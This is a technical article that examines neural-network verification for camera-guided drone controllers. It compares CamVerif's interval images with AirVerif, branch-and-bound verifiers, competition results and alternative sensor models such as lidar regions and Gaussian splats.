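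*D* is at least 0.25 in both cases, so the network never turns left. This method, called branch and bound, splits on an undecided neuron, computes new bounds for each half, and keeps splitting wherever the bounds are inconclusive.

CamVerif uses alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound and can run on graphics processors. The "alpha" part tunes the bounds, including the slopes of the lines that bound the outputs of undecided neurons from below. The "beta" part includes each assumption made in a split, such as *x* ≥ *y*, when calculating the bounds.

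*k* undecided neurons can produce up to 2*ᵏ* cases, about a million for 20 neurons and a trillion for 40. The program usually checks far fewer, because it drops a branch as soon as the bounds settle it, and one split often fixes the signs of other neurons. Wider pixel ranges leave more neurons undecided, so the same network can be easy to verify on one interval image and very hard on another.

For networks with only a few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead. This is rarely practical with thousands of pixel values, so verifiers of image networks mostly split neurons.

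The annual competition for these programs shows how much splitting adds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It proved none of the 200 properties in the CIFAR-100 benchmark of small photographs, while alpha-beta-CROWN, which does split, proved 127. The comparison favours splitting because the benchmark's designers had removed the properties that basic linear bounds could prove.

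### The worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because it only requires running the network on it.

Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with the three values *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the network computes

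1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃).

The result is 1 if any of the three values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds the results for all *n* clauses, and the sum can reach *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the sum can reach *n* would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the proof must exclude. The published version computes ReLU(ε − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This test fails because *x* = 0.5 gives 0 and passes. If every input is 0.5, the values in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and every puzzle appears to have a solution.

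The fix is to require ReLU(0.5 − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The left side is the distance between *x* and 0.5, which equals 0.5 only when *x* is 0 or 1, so the hardness result still holds.

Practical verification problems are often manageable, though hard cases exist. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU neurons each and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Four tools also solved all 100 problems in a benchmark made from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

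### Three questions for every interval image

For each command, CamVerif uses alpha-beta-CROWN to check whether the interval image contains an image for which that command has the highest score. If not, CamVerif rules the command out; otherwise, it moves the whole region of positions in the corresponding direction. The drone has three commands, so each interval image needs three queries.

In the smallest scene, CamVerif took 204 seconds to examine 12 positions of the starting cube. That is 17 seconds per position for an interval image and three queries, so a query took less than 6 seconds on average.

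In the far more detailed Buildings scene, CamVerif spent about 48 minutes on 12 positions. The first interval image took three minutes to render. If the others took as long, rendering used 36 minutes. That left about 12 minutes for 36 queries and all other work, or at most about 20 seconds per query. Rendering the interval images therefore seems to have taken more time than analysing the network.

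The queries also tie CamVerif to networks that alpha-beta-CROWN can analyse, whereas AirVerif could use any program that turns an image into a command.

### Ranges without relations

Branch and bound can give an exact answer for the box, but the box contains images that no camera would take. Suppose a black tree trunk, one pixel wide, stands against a white sky. As the drone moves sideways within its region, the trunk jumps from one pixel to the next. The two pixels are (0, 255) before the jump and (255, 0) after, so their values always add up to 255.

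Suppose a black tree trunk, one pixel wide against a white background, can appear in either of two adjacent columns. In each row the trunk crosses, the two pixels are then (0, 255) or (255, 0), and their sum is always 255. The interval image gives each pixel the range from 0 to 255, so the sum can be anything from 0 to 510. It therefore includes (0, 0), where the trunk is twice as wide, and (255, 255), where it has vanished. If the trunk is 20 pixels high, the camera can record only two of the roughly one trillion black-and-white combinations that the interval image allows for these 40 pixels.

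Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(*p* + *q* − 400) from the two pixel values *p* and *q*, and a positive result makes the network go straight. The neuron stays at zero in every real image but can reach 110 in the box. The verifier correctly finds an image in the box that makes the network go straight, so CamVerif tracks drone paths into the tree that no real drone would follow.

A better network verifier can't prevent this, since the image really is in the box. CamVerif has to split the region of positions until the trunk stays in one pixel throughout each piece.

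Habeeb and colleagues report that CamVerif ruled out 35.63% of the possible commands on average across the test scenes. It ruled out two-thirds in the smallest scene, but none of the 1,209 commands in a scene built from a street map of London. The figures don't distinguish between remaining commands that some real image would cause and those that only the extra images in the box allow.

### ImageStars

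An ImageStar is a set of images that can preserve relations between pixels. Each image in the set is the sum of a base image and several generator images, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Linear inequalities limit the coefficients.

For the two pixels at the tree trunk, the base image could be (0, 255) and the only generator (1, −1), with a coefficient *c* between 0 and 255. The set contains exactly the images (*c*, 255 − *c*). A neuron that adds the two pixels gets 255 from the base image and 0 from the generator, so the sum is always 255. The image with the trunk missing is no longer in the set, although grey mixtures such as (128, 127) still are.

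Convolutional and fully connected layers are easy to handle because a program can apply their weights to the base image and each generator separately. At an undecided ReLU neuron, an exact analysis splits the set in two and adds an inequality to each half, so ImageStars can multiply like the cases in branch and bound. An approximate analysis avoids the split by keeping one larger set.

These sets can also use a lot of memory. If all 7,203 values vary independently, the set needs 7,203 generators with 7,203 numbers each, or about 52 million numbers for the first layer alone. The verifiers CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, a simpler kind of set in which each coefficient has its own fixed range and no inequalities link the coefficients.

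ImageStars would help CamVerif only if its renderer supplied the relations between pixels. An interval image no longer contains those relations, so an ImageStar made from one describes the same box. The renderer would have to record, for example, that one pixel turns white exactly when its neighbour turns black. VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for verification problems, can express linear conditions such as *p* + *q* = 255, but not every tool supports all of its features yet.

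### Merging neurons

Another way to reduce the computation is to verify a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that has one input *x*, two ReLU neurons and one output. The weights into the neurons are 10 and 1, and the weights out of them are 3 and 4. For positive inputs, the output is 3 · 10*x* + 4 · *x* = 34*x*.

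To merge the neurons, the method takes the larger incoming weight, 10, and adds the outgoing weights to get 7. The merged network outputs 70*x*. If a verifier proves that this output stays below some limit, the original network's output stays below that limit too.

Suppose we want to know whether the output can exceed 800 when *x* is between 20 and 21. The original network reaches at most 714, so it cannot. The merged network gives 1,400 even at *x* = 20, which is a spurious counterexample. Splitting the neuron again would remove the counterexample, but it would also restore the original network and waste the effort of merging.

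Cohen and colleagues instead raise the merged network's limit from 800 to 1,486. The merged output is at least 1,400 and the original output is at most 714, so the merged output is always at least 686 higher. If the merged output is at most 800 + 686 = 1,486, the original output is therefore at most 800. The merged network's maximum is 1,470, so the proof succeeds without splitting.

In larger networks, increasing a neuron's value can raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. The method first splits each neuron into up to four copies, each with a consistent effect on the output, then merges only copies of the same kind. In tests on ACAS Xu and on networks that recognise handwritten digits, adjusting the limit let the method complete more proofs in the available time, with far fewer refinement steps.

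This would be of limited use for the drone because its network is already small, and a smaller one would still receive the same box of images.

### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP gives each benchmark a total time budget, usually six hours, which the benchmark's designers divide among the individual problems. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). All tools run on cloud computers of equal cost.

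Alpha-beta-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's 2026 results on six vision benchmarks. In each problem, the tool must either prove that the network's answer stays correct for every image in a given set or find an image in the set for which the answer is wrong.

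| Benchmark | Network parameters | Input values | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min on average | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
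| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The drone's 7,203 input values are well within this range. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network, VGGNet16, but left more than a third unsolved for vision transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters. The problems also differ, since some of those for VGGNet16 change only a single pixel and the transformer benchmark excludes the easy cases.

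MetaRoom is the closest to CamVerif's task because its pixel ranges come from camera movement. It projects a dense point cloud from different camera positions and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm forwards or backwards. The drone's 1 cm starting cube is 500 times as long as that 0.02 mm range and also allows sideways and vertical movement.

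The transformer benchmark also differs from interval images because it lets every colour value change by one step out of 255. An interval image keeps most pixels almost fixed and lets a few along the edges of objects vary over nearly the full range. The competition results therefore don't show how well verifiers work on interval images from larger regions.

CamVerif's safety proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. If the verifier wrongly rules out a command, CamVerif never examines the flights that follow from that command. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that included missing or invalid counterexamples. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT had 94.

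Wrong "safe" answers are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples. The tool ACT answered "safe" on all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had excluded images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark would be unlikely to expose a wrong "safe" answer. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs with their "safe" answers.

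## How far did verification with interval images scale?

CamVerif uses an interval image and a network verifier to find every command the network might give in one region of positions. Habeeb and colleagues' CheckSafetyII algorithm repeats this at each step to cover a whole flight. In their 2024 experiments, CamVerif finished on every large scene where AirVerif had failed, but only over flights of about ten metres or less.

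### A tree of possible positions

CheckSafetyII builds a tree of regions, with the starting cube at its root.

1. Take a region at the end of a branch that does not yet lie wholly in the target.
2. Compute its interval image and use alpha-beta-CROWN to find the commands that the network could give.
3. For each of these commands, move the whole region by one control step and add the result to the tree as a new node.
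4. Check whether the sweep from the old region to each new one touches a triangle of the scene. If it does, work out whether a real drone could cause this collision, and return "unsafe" if one could.
5. When every branch ends in the target, return "safe".

Unlike AirVerif, which cuts regions into pieces at every step, CheckSafetyII never cuts the nodes of its tree, so every node is a copy of the starting cube in a new place. A node has up to three children, one for each command. If the interval images leave only one command at every node, the tree is a single chain. This happened in six of the test scenes, where CamVerif needed 12 nodes for a flight of 10.5 metres.

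The published algorithm has a small flaw at the target plane that can make CamVerif return "unsafe" for a safe flight. AirVerif removes the part of a region that has reached the target, but CheckSafetyII keeps moving the whole region if any part of it is still outside. In the analysis, a drone that has already arrived could then hit an obstacle behind the plane. This can happen only if the 1 cm cube lies across the plane at the end of a step, and it never makes an unsafe scene look safe. Removing the part inside the target would fix the flaw.

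### Tracing a collision back

Many collisions in the tree are spurious. If the network might turn the drone left from some positions in a node, the whole cube moves left, including positions from which the drone would actually go straight. The interval image may also allow a left turn that no real image causes. The CheckReach procedure therefore examines each collision.

1. Keep only the part of the moved region that drones reach by passing through the triangle.
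2. Shift this part back along the branch to the latest node with more than one possible command. If there is no such node, every drone in the starting cube flies this route, so the collision is real.
3. Compute an interval image for the part alone. If the network can give only the branch's own command there, keep the part whole. Otherwise, divide it and keep the pieces where the network certainly gives that command.
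4. Repeat from the second step for each piece. If no piece is left, the collision is spurious.

CheckReach can skip nodes with a single command because all the drones in them move the same way. This requires CheckSafetyII to add all of a node's children before it checks any of them for collisions. Otherwise, a node with two possible commands could appear to have only one.

In Habeeb and colleagues' example, the drones fly straight for two steps and reach a region where the interval image allows both left and right. The left branch then continues straight and hits a triangle. CheckReach shifts the colliding part back to that region. The interval image of this smaller part still allows both commands, so CheckReach divides it and finds a piece from which the network always turns left. Every earlier node allowed only one command, so some drones do fly from the starting cube into the triangle.

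If a collision turns out to be spurious, the tree does not change. The branch continues through the obstacle with the whole cube, even if CheckReach has just shown that no drone takes this route. Its later nodes take as much computation as any others and can cause more spurious collisions, each of which must be checked separately.

### Why cubes alone cannot finish the proof

To divide a part, CamVerif draws a box around it and cuts the box into *n* × *n* × *n* equal pieces. It computes an interval image for every piece that overlaps the part. It keeps the pieces where the branch's command is the only possible one, discards those where the command is impossible, and cuts the undecided ones again. After *k* rounds, it divides any pieces still undecided into image-invariant regions, as AirVerif does. The paper does not give the values of *n* and *k*.

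The last step is necessary because of positions near a boundary between two commands. If the network turns left on one side of a plane and goes straight on the other, any piece that the plane crosses contains images for both commands, however small the piece is. Its interval image therefore can't determine a single command.

For example, suppose *n* is 2 and the plane crosses a cube parallel to one of its faces. The first round produces eight pieces, and the plane crosses four of them. The second round cuts these four into 32, and the plane crosses 16 of them. After ten rounds, more than a million pieces are still undecided, although together they fill only about a thousandth of the cube.

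CamVerif cannot discard the undecided pieces, because it could then miss a drone that crashes and would no longer be sound. Treating them all as crashes would make it incomplete, since it could return "unsafe" for a safe scene. The final division into image-invariant regions leaves nothing undecided, because each region has only one image and therefore one command. The proof that CheckSafetyII is complete relies on this.

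The fallback can also bring back the long computation that interval images were meant to avoid. An undecided piece is small and contains few image-invariant regions, but each region's definition still involves every vertex and edge in the scene. In the Buildings scene, AirVerif needed an average of 24 minutes per region. If *n* is 2 and *k* is 3, a single plane across the cube leaves 64 undecided pieces with at least two regions each. At 24 minutes per region, dividing these pieces into regions would take at least 51 hours. CamVerif's whole proof for that scene took 48 minutes and needed no refinement.

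Some of this work may be avoidable. The published version of CheckReach finishes the whole division before it traces any piece further back. If it traced the decided pieces first, it could often confirm a real collision without using the fallback.

### CamVerif against AirVerif

Habeeb and colleagues report times for both tools on the same type of desktop computer. The table shows some of the scenes that CamVerif proved safe, each from a 1 cm starting cube. The target was 6.5 metres away in the scenes with 5,187 and 11,091 edges and 10.5 metres away in the others. The last column gives the share of all possible commands that the interval images ruled out.

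| Scene | Edges | AirVerif | CamVerif | Nodes | Commands ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 36 | 2 min 58 s | 3 min 24 s | 12 | 67% |
| Road | 39 | 2 min 6 s | 3 h 9 min | 84 | 49% |
| Road | 336 | 17 min 18 s | 12 min 1 s | 12 | 67% |
| Road | 636 | 27 min 38 s | 4 h 45 min | 145 | 28% |
| Road | 786 | failed | 1 h 14 min | 153 | 27% |
| Buildings | 5,187 | failed | 48 min | 12 | 64% |
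| Pine trees | 11,091 | failed | 1 h 4 min | 9 | 67% |
| Warehouse | 50,376 | failed | 35 h 37 min | 218 | 12% |
| London, first scene | 68,400 | failed | 82 h 25 min | 403 | 0% |
| London, second scene | 95,850 | failed | 76 h 25 min | 397 | 0.4% |

AirVerif failed on all 12 scenes with more than 700 edges, and CamVerif proved all 12 safe. (The paper's text gives 11, but its table lists 12.) In the scene with 786 edges, AirVerif could handle only a quarter of the starting cube at a time, while CamVerif covered the whole cube in one run. CamVerif also found a collision in 63 minutes from the 3 cm cube on which AirVerif had hung.

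AirVerif did better on the smaller scenes. According to the paper, of the 15 cases where both tools finished, AirVerif was clearly faster in five, CamVerif was clearly faster in four, and the times were within 20% of each other in six. But based on the times in the paper's table, AirVerif was clearly faster in eight, CamVerif was clearly faster in three, and the times were within 20% in four. One of those eight, a scene with 39 edges, has a different AirVerif time in each of the two papers.

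Most of the AirVerif times seem to come from the 2023 experiments. Habeeb and colleagues placed the target 9.5 metres away in those experiments, so AirVerif probably had a slightly shorter flight to verify.

The results for unsafe scenes are more limited. CamVerif found collisions from 1 cm cubes in six cases, each in under two minutes and after three nodes. According to the paper's introduction, the method can detect unsafe trajectories in scenes with tens of thousands of edges, but the scenes where it found collisions had at most 313. How well it finds collisions in large scenes is therefore untested.

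The two London results also prove less about the network than their size suggests. In the first scene, the interval images ruled out no commands, so every sequence of left, straight and right remained possible, and none led to a collision. The proof therefore holds for any network with the same three commands, including one that chooses them at random. A geometric check of the space ahead would have given the same result without computing any interval images.

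In the second London scene, the images ruled out 5 of 1,191 commands. The largest scene where they noticeably restricted the vehicle's choices was the warehouse with 50,376 edges, and even there 88% of the commands remained.

### How the cost per node grows

CamVerif's average time per node, its total time divided by the number of nodes it examines, is about 17 seconds at 36 edges, 60 seconds at 336, 242 seconds at 5,187 and 736 seconds at 68,400. Over this range, the number of edges grows by a factor of 1,900 and the time per node by a factor of 43, so the time per node grows roughly as the square root of the number of edges.

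This is slower than expected from how the method works. CamVerif computes an interval image one triangle at a time, so doubling the number of triangles should about double the time. Comparing similar scenes shows the effect of triangle count more clearly.

| Scenes | Edges | Nodes | Time per node | Time per node, divided by edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads with a single chain of nodes | 36 | 12 | 17 s | 0.47 s |
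| | 66 | 12 | 24 s | 0.36 s |
| | 186 | 12 | 44 s | 0.24 s |
| | 336 | 12 | 60 s | 0.18 s |
| Warehouses | 23,556 | 214 | 281 s | 0.012 s |
| | 29,496 | 216 | 361 s | 0.012 s |
| | 50,376 | 218 | 588 s | 0.012 s |
| London | 68,400 | 403 | 736 s | 0.011 s |
| | 95,850 | 397 | 693 s | 0.007 s |

In the three warehouses, the time per node rises roughly in proportion to the number of edges. The warehouses are the fairest comparison among the large scenes because they have the same robot, starting cube and distance, and nearly the same number of nodes.

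The slower growth across different kinds of scenes probably comes from where the edges are. In a small road scene, most of the triangles are in front of the drone. A model of a London district contains many buildings outside the camera's view, and the program can discard their triangles quickly. Adding detail that the camera can see is therefore likely to take more computation than the square-root trend implies.

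On the roads, the network queries at each node may also contribute, because the computation they need depends more on what is in the camera's view than on the total number of edges.

The averages also don't show how times vary within a scene. Li and colleagues later timed single interval images made with the same method, using camera regions 2 cm wide. In the pine-tree scene, an image took 222 seconds at one camera position and 110 seconds at another. In a street-map scene, an image took 26 minutes at both positions they tested, more than twice CamVerif's average for a London node. The larger region explains little of that gap, since tripling the region's width added only three minutes.

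The number of nodes is harder to predict than the time per node. In the road scene with 313 edges, each node took 13 seconds, less than in the smallest scene, but the proof needed 548 nodes and took almost two hours. The number of nodes depends on how often the interval images leave several commands possible, which is hard to predict from a scene's edge count.

### A simple scene that took three hours

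Two of the road scenes have 39 edges. CamVerif proved one of them safe in 218 seconds with a single chain of 12 nodes. The other took CamVerif 11,340 seconds, just over three hours, while AirVerif needed 126 seconds.

The slow scene's 84 nodes would have taken about 25 minutes at the other scene's rate of 18 seconds per node. CamVerif probably spent most of the remaining time on three spurious collisions, for which it had to divide regions into 240 pieces. That works out to about 41 seconds per piece, more than twice as long as for a whole node in the other scene. Some pieces may have needed the fallback to image-invariant regions, but the paper does not report how often CamVerif used it.

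Interval images aren't worth using in a scene this simple. A 1 cm cube contains so few image-invariant regions that AirVerif can compute them all and determine exactly which commands occur. CamVerif avoids that computation, but then has to rule out crashes on routes that no drone takes.

Extra branches can slow verification even without refinement. CamVerif encountered no spurious collisions in the scene with 636 edges, but it examined 145 nodes and took ten times as long as AirVerif.

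The slow 39-edge scene is also the only one in the 2024 experiments where CamVerif needed refinement to prove safety. In all the other safe scenes, including the 12 large ones, no sweep touched anything. Those results show that CamVerif can build the tree for a large scene, but they do not test how it handles spurious collisions.

### Flights of 25.5 metres

CamVerif did use refinement in large scenes when Habeeb and colleagues moved the target to 25.5 metres. They ran it for 20 hours on each of five scenes, and it neither proved safety nor found a real collision in any of them.

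| Scene | Edges | Proof for a shorter flight | Nodes after 20 hours at 25.5 m | Spurious collisions | Pieces in refinement | Commands ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 7,779 | 6.5 m: 3 h 5 min, 44 nodes | 550 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| Trees | 9,987 | 6.5 m: 39 min, 9 nodes | 198 | 4 | 275 | 3% |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m: 1 h 4 min, 9 nodes | 117 | 2 | 513 | 1% |
| Warehouse | 29,496 | 10.5 m: 21 h 39 min, 216 nodes | 137 | 2 | 77 | 16% |
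| Warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m: 35 h 37 min, 218 nodes | 140 | 2 | 30 | 15% |

The two warehouse runs had little chance of finishing, since even the 10.5-metre proofs had taken more than 20 hours. The other three runs are more informative because they began from the same starting cubes as the 6.5-metre flights. In the scene with 9,987 edges, the flight was four times as long as the 6.5-metre one, and CamVerif was still running after 30 times as many hours as the shorter flight had needed.

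In the pine-tree scene, the interval images ruled out 18 commands on the short flight but only 4 on the long one. The first stretch of the long flight is the same as the short flight, so the images should have ruled out about as many commands, or more. Something besides the distance may have changed between these runs, but the paper does not explain the difference.

CamVerif made progress in all five runs, whereas AirVerif hung on the same scenes. In four of the runs, CamVerif identified a total of ten collisions as spurious, so refinement can work in scenes with tens of thousands of edges. Habeeb and colleagues write that CamVerif can prove every scene in the experiments safe, given enough time. It has already done so for the shorter flights. For the 25.5-metre flights, their theorem guarantees only that the algorithm will eventually return an answer, which could be "unsafe".

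The time needed depends largely on how the tree grows. At the pace of the smallest scene, a flight of 25.5 metres takes about 29 steps. If all three commands stayed possible at every step, the tree would have 34 trillion nodes. In the scene with 9,987 edges, CamVerif took an average of six minutes per node, including refinement. At that rate, the full tree would take almost 400 million years.

Most of those nodes would be duplicates with identical interval images, because the order of the commands does not affect where the cube ends up. If CamVerif stored each region only once, it would have at most 4,495 nodes to process, which would take about 19 days. CheckReach would then have to trace each collision back along several routes.

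It is unclear whether CamVerif already stores each region only once. With no commands ruled out, a plain tree of 12 steps would have more than 260,000 nodes, but the first London scene had only 403. Storing each region once would give 364 nodes for 12 steps and 455 for 13, which is consistent with 403. But the scene with 313 edges had 548 nodes, more than this method would allow, even though the target was equally far away. CamVerif may instead have used longer steps in London, but the paper mentions neither possibility.

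The 19-day estimate also leaves out the worst case for refinement. If a spurious collision required the fallback, CamVerif would have to compute image-invariant regions in scenes where AirVerif could not finish even the 6.5-metre flights. The theorem assumes that each solver call for these regions eventually returns.

The group has not since published results for longer flights or larger scenes. Habeeb's thesis (2024), which the Indian Institute of Science put online in April 2025, presents interval images in its first part as the way to improve on image-invariant regions. The second part compares different versions of a retrained network.

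Prabhakar (2026), a co-author of both drone papers, still describes scalability as a key challenge in *Abstractions for Scalable Verification of AI-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, an August talk at the IMDEA Software Institute. Prabhakar combines interval images with interval neural networks, which simplify the network in a similar way. The ongoing work includes compositional analysis, which verifies parts of a system separately. For a drone, the parts could be successive stretches of a long flight, provided that every position at the end of one stretch lies within the starting region of the next.

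## What other ways are there to bound what a camera can see?

CamVerif's interval images work for scenes made of triangles and for a camera that always points the same way. Other groups have built explicit models of different sensors and scenes, and some of their methods allow the camera to turn.

### Dividing a floor plan along laser beams

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) divided space into regions several years before AirVerif did. Their robot moves on a flat floor among straight-sided obstacles and measures distances by lidar. The lidar sends out laser beams at evenly spaced angles and, like the drone's camera, never turns.

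Lidar readings change whenever the robot moves, so Sun and colleagues looked for regions in which each beam keeps hitting the same straight edge, rather than regions with identical readings. Within such a region, the readings depend linearly on the robot's position. For example, if a beam points straight at a wall, moving 10 cm towards the wall shortens the reading by 10 cm, wherever in the region the robot starts.

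A beam switches to a different edge when it sweeps past a corner. The program therefore draws a line from every corner backwards along each beam's direction until it meets an obstacle. These lines and the obstacle edges divide the floor into regions. The table shows the results for a floor plan with 12 corners.

| Laser beams | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 137 | 0.03 s |
| 38 | 2,418 | 0.5 s |
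| 120 | 23,347 | 8 s |
| 218 | 76,337 | 37 s |
| 298 | 142,487 | 87 s |

The number of regions grows roughly as the square of the number of beams, as expected for lines in a plane. The program finds the regions from the points where the lines cross, without calling a solver. AirVerif took an average of 24 minutes per region in the Buildings scene, but that scene is three-dimensional and far more detailed.

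Analysing the network takes much longer than dividing the floor into regions. AirVerif runs the network once per region, but lidar readings vary within a region, so a solver must find which ReLU neurons can be active together. A network with 32 neurons has 4.3 billion combinations of active and inactive neurons. Only 11 of them occurred in the region that Sun and colleagues tested, and the solver found them in 2.8 seconds. For a network with two layers of 40 neurons, eight regions took 54 to 216 seconds each. At the average of 124 seconds, 142,487 regions would take 205 days.

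The solver then checks which regions the robot can move between, testing groups of regions first to save work. Finally, the method works backwards from the obstacles and removes every region from which the robot might reach one. The remaining regions are safe starting positions. This analysis covers the whole floor, whereas AirVerif examines one small cube at a time. The method is sound but may leave out some safe positions. Sun and colleagues timed the stages separately and give no total for a complete floor plan.

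### A runway camera written as a network

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) represents the camera on an aircraft approaching a runway as a neural network. The camera takes black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The scene contains only two straight lines, the left and right edges of a runway 40 metres wide and three kilometres long.

A ReLU network can only compute functions made of linear pieces, but projecting a scene onto a camera image requires dividing by depth, which is not linear. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. The division happens in this change of coordinates, so the network only has to compute which pixels the line between the two ends passes through.

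A line in the image, such as a runway edge, passes through a pixel if it crosses one of the pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, and the sign of a linear expression shows which side a point is on. ReLU neurons can compare signs, because two numbers *a* and *b* have the same sign exactly when |*a* + *b*| = |*a*| + |*b*|, and |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The test would miss a runway edge short enough to fit inside one pixel, because it crosses none of the sides.

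Joining this network to the controller gives a single network that turns the aircraft's position into a command. An ordinary network verifier can bound the commands for a whole range of positions. The combined network computes all the pixels from the same line, so this method keeps relations between them that an interval image loses.

The camera network needs 68 neurons per pixel for each line. At 16 by 16 pixels, the two runway edges need 34,816 neurons, while the controller has 256 neurons. At the drone's resolution of 49 by 49 pixels, the 36 edges of the smallest road scene would need 5.9 million neurons. The network would still draw only outlines, without colours or hidden surfaces.

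To follow the landing over time, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the image coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 cells and built a table of possible moves between them. Building and checking this table took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds, depending on how much the command could vary within a cell. The check covered 20 steps, or two seconds of flight, in which the aircraft travels 50 metres. The network verifier then took an average of 76 seconds per cell, which would come to 3.6 days for all the cells. The method is sound but incomplete.

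### Scenes made of blobs

AbstractSplat, the tool that Li and colleagues compared with interval images, replaces triangles with Gaussian splats, which are soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. A program can fit the blobs to photographs of a real place, so nobody has to draw the scene by hand. The test scenes range from a Lego bulldozer with 56,989 blobs to an airport with 878,217.

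An ordinary splat renderer computes the colour of a pixel in four steps.

1. Express each blob's position and shape relative to the camera.
2. Project the blob onto the image, where it becomes a soft ellipse.
3. Calculate the blob's effective opacity at the pixel, which is highest at the centre of the ellipse and fades outwards.
4. Blend the colours from front to back. Each blob contributes its colour in proportion to its effective opacity, dimmed by all the blobs in front of it.

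In the third step, a blob with opacity *o* and centre *m* has an effective opacity at pixel *u* of

*a* = *o* · exp(−½ · (*u* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*u* − *m*)),

where the 2 × 2 matrix *S* describes the size and shape of the ellipse. For a round blob with an opacity of 0.8 and a standard deviation of two pixels, the effective opacity is 0.8 at the centre and 0.49 two pixels away.

AbstractSplat carries out the same steps for a whole range of camera poses. It uses CROWN, the linear bound propagation method that alpha-beta-CROWN builds on, to bound each intermediate result above and below by linear functions of the pose. Li and colleagues prove that the final colour ranges cover every image the renderer can produce from those poses.

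The precision of the bounds depends on how far the camera moves. Projection divides by depth, so the method has to enclose the curve 1/*x* between two straight lines. If the depth varies from 10 to 11 metres, the lines are never more than 0.001 apart. If it varies from 10 to 20 metres, a range ten times as wide, the gap reaches 0.05, about 55 times as large.

### A series for the matrix inverse

The inverse of *S* is harder to bound, because the usual formula divides by the determinant of *S*. If the determinant can come close to zero, the range of the result becomes very large.

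AbstractSplat replaces the division with a series. For ordinary numbers, 1/(1 − *e*) = 1 + *e* + *e*² + *e*³ + … whenever *e* lies between −1 and 1. For matrices, the method takes the inverse *S*₀⁻¹ at the centre of the range and calculates the deviation *E* = *I* − *S* · *S*₀⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. Then

*S*⁻¹ = *S*₀⁻¹ · (*I* + *E* + *E*² + *E*³ + …).

The terms contain only additions and multiplications, which linear bounds handle better than division. The program normally stops after the eighth power and adds a margin for the missing terms. If ‖*E*‖ is the size of the deviation, this margin is at most

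‖*S*₀⁻¹‖ · ‖*E*‖⁹ / (1 − ‖*E*‖).

The margin is about a billionth of ‖*S*₀⁻¹‖ for a deviation of 0.1, and 0.4% of it for a deviation of 0.5. If the deviation could reach 1, the series might not converge, so the program splits the range of poses first. In an example by Li and colleagues, the bounds on an inverse had a width of 1.22 with the usual formula and 0.70 with the series. Random sampling found a width of 0.66, so the series bounds could not be much tighter.

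Long, thin blobs remain a problem because their matrices are nearly impossible to invert. In one case, the entries of *S* varied by about 1%, but the first entry of the inverse ranged from 37.9 to 51.9. Li and colleagues retrained the bulldozer scene with a penalty on thin blobs, and the colour ranges became much narrower. Engineers can therefore build a scene that is easier to verify, provided that it still matches the real place.

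### Occlusion without sorting

The renderer sorts the blobs by depth before blending them. When the depth ranges of two blobs overlap, either could be in front, so their order is not fixed.

Suppose a red blob with an effective opacity of 0.5 and a green one with 0.8 cover the same pixel. If red is in front, the pixel receives 0.5 of red and (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.4 of green. If green is in front, it receives 0.8 of green and (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1 of red.

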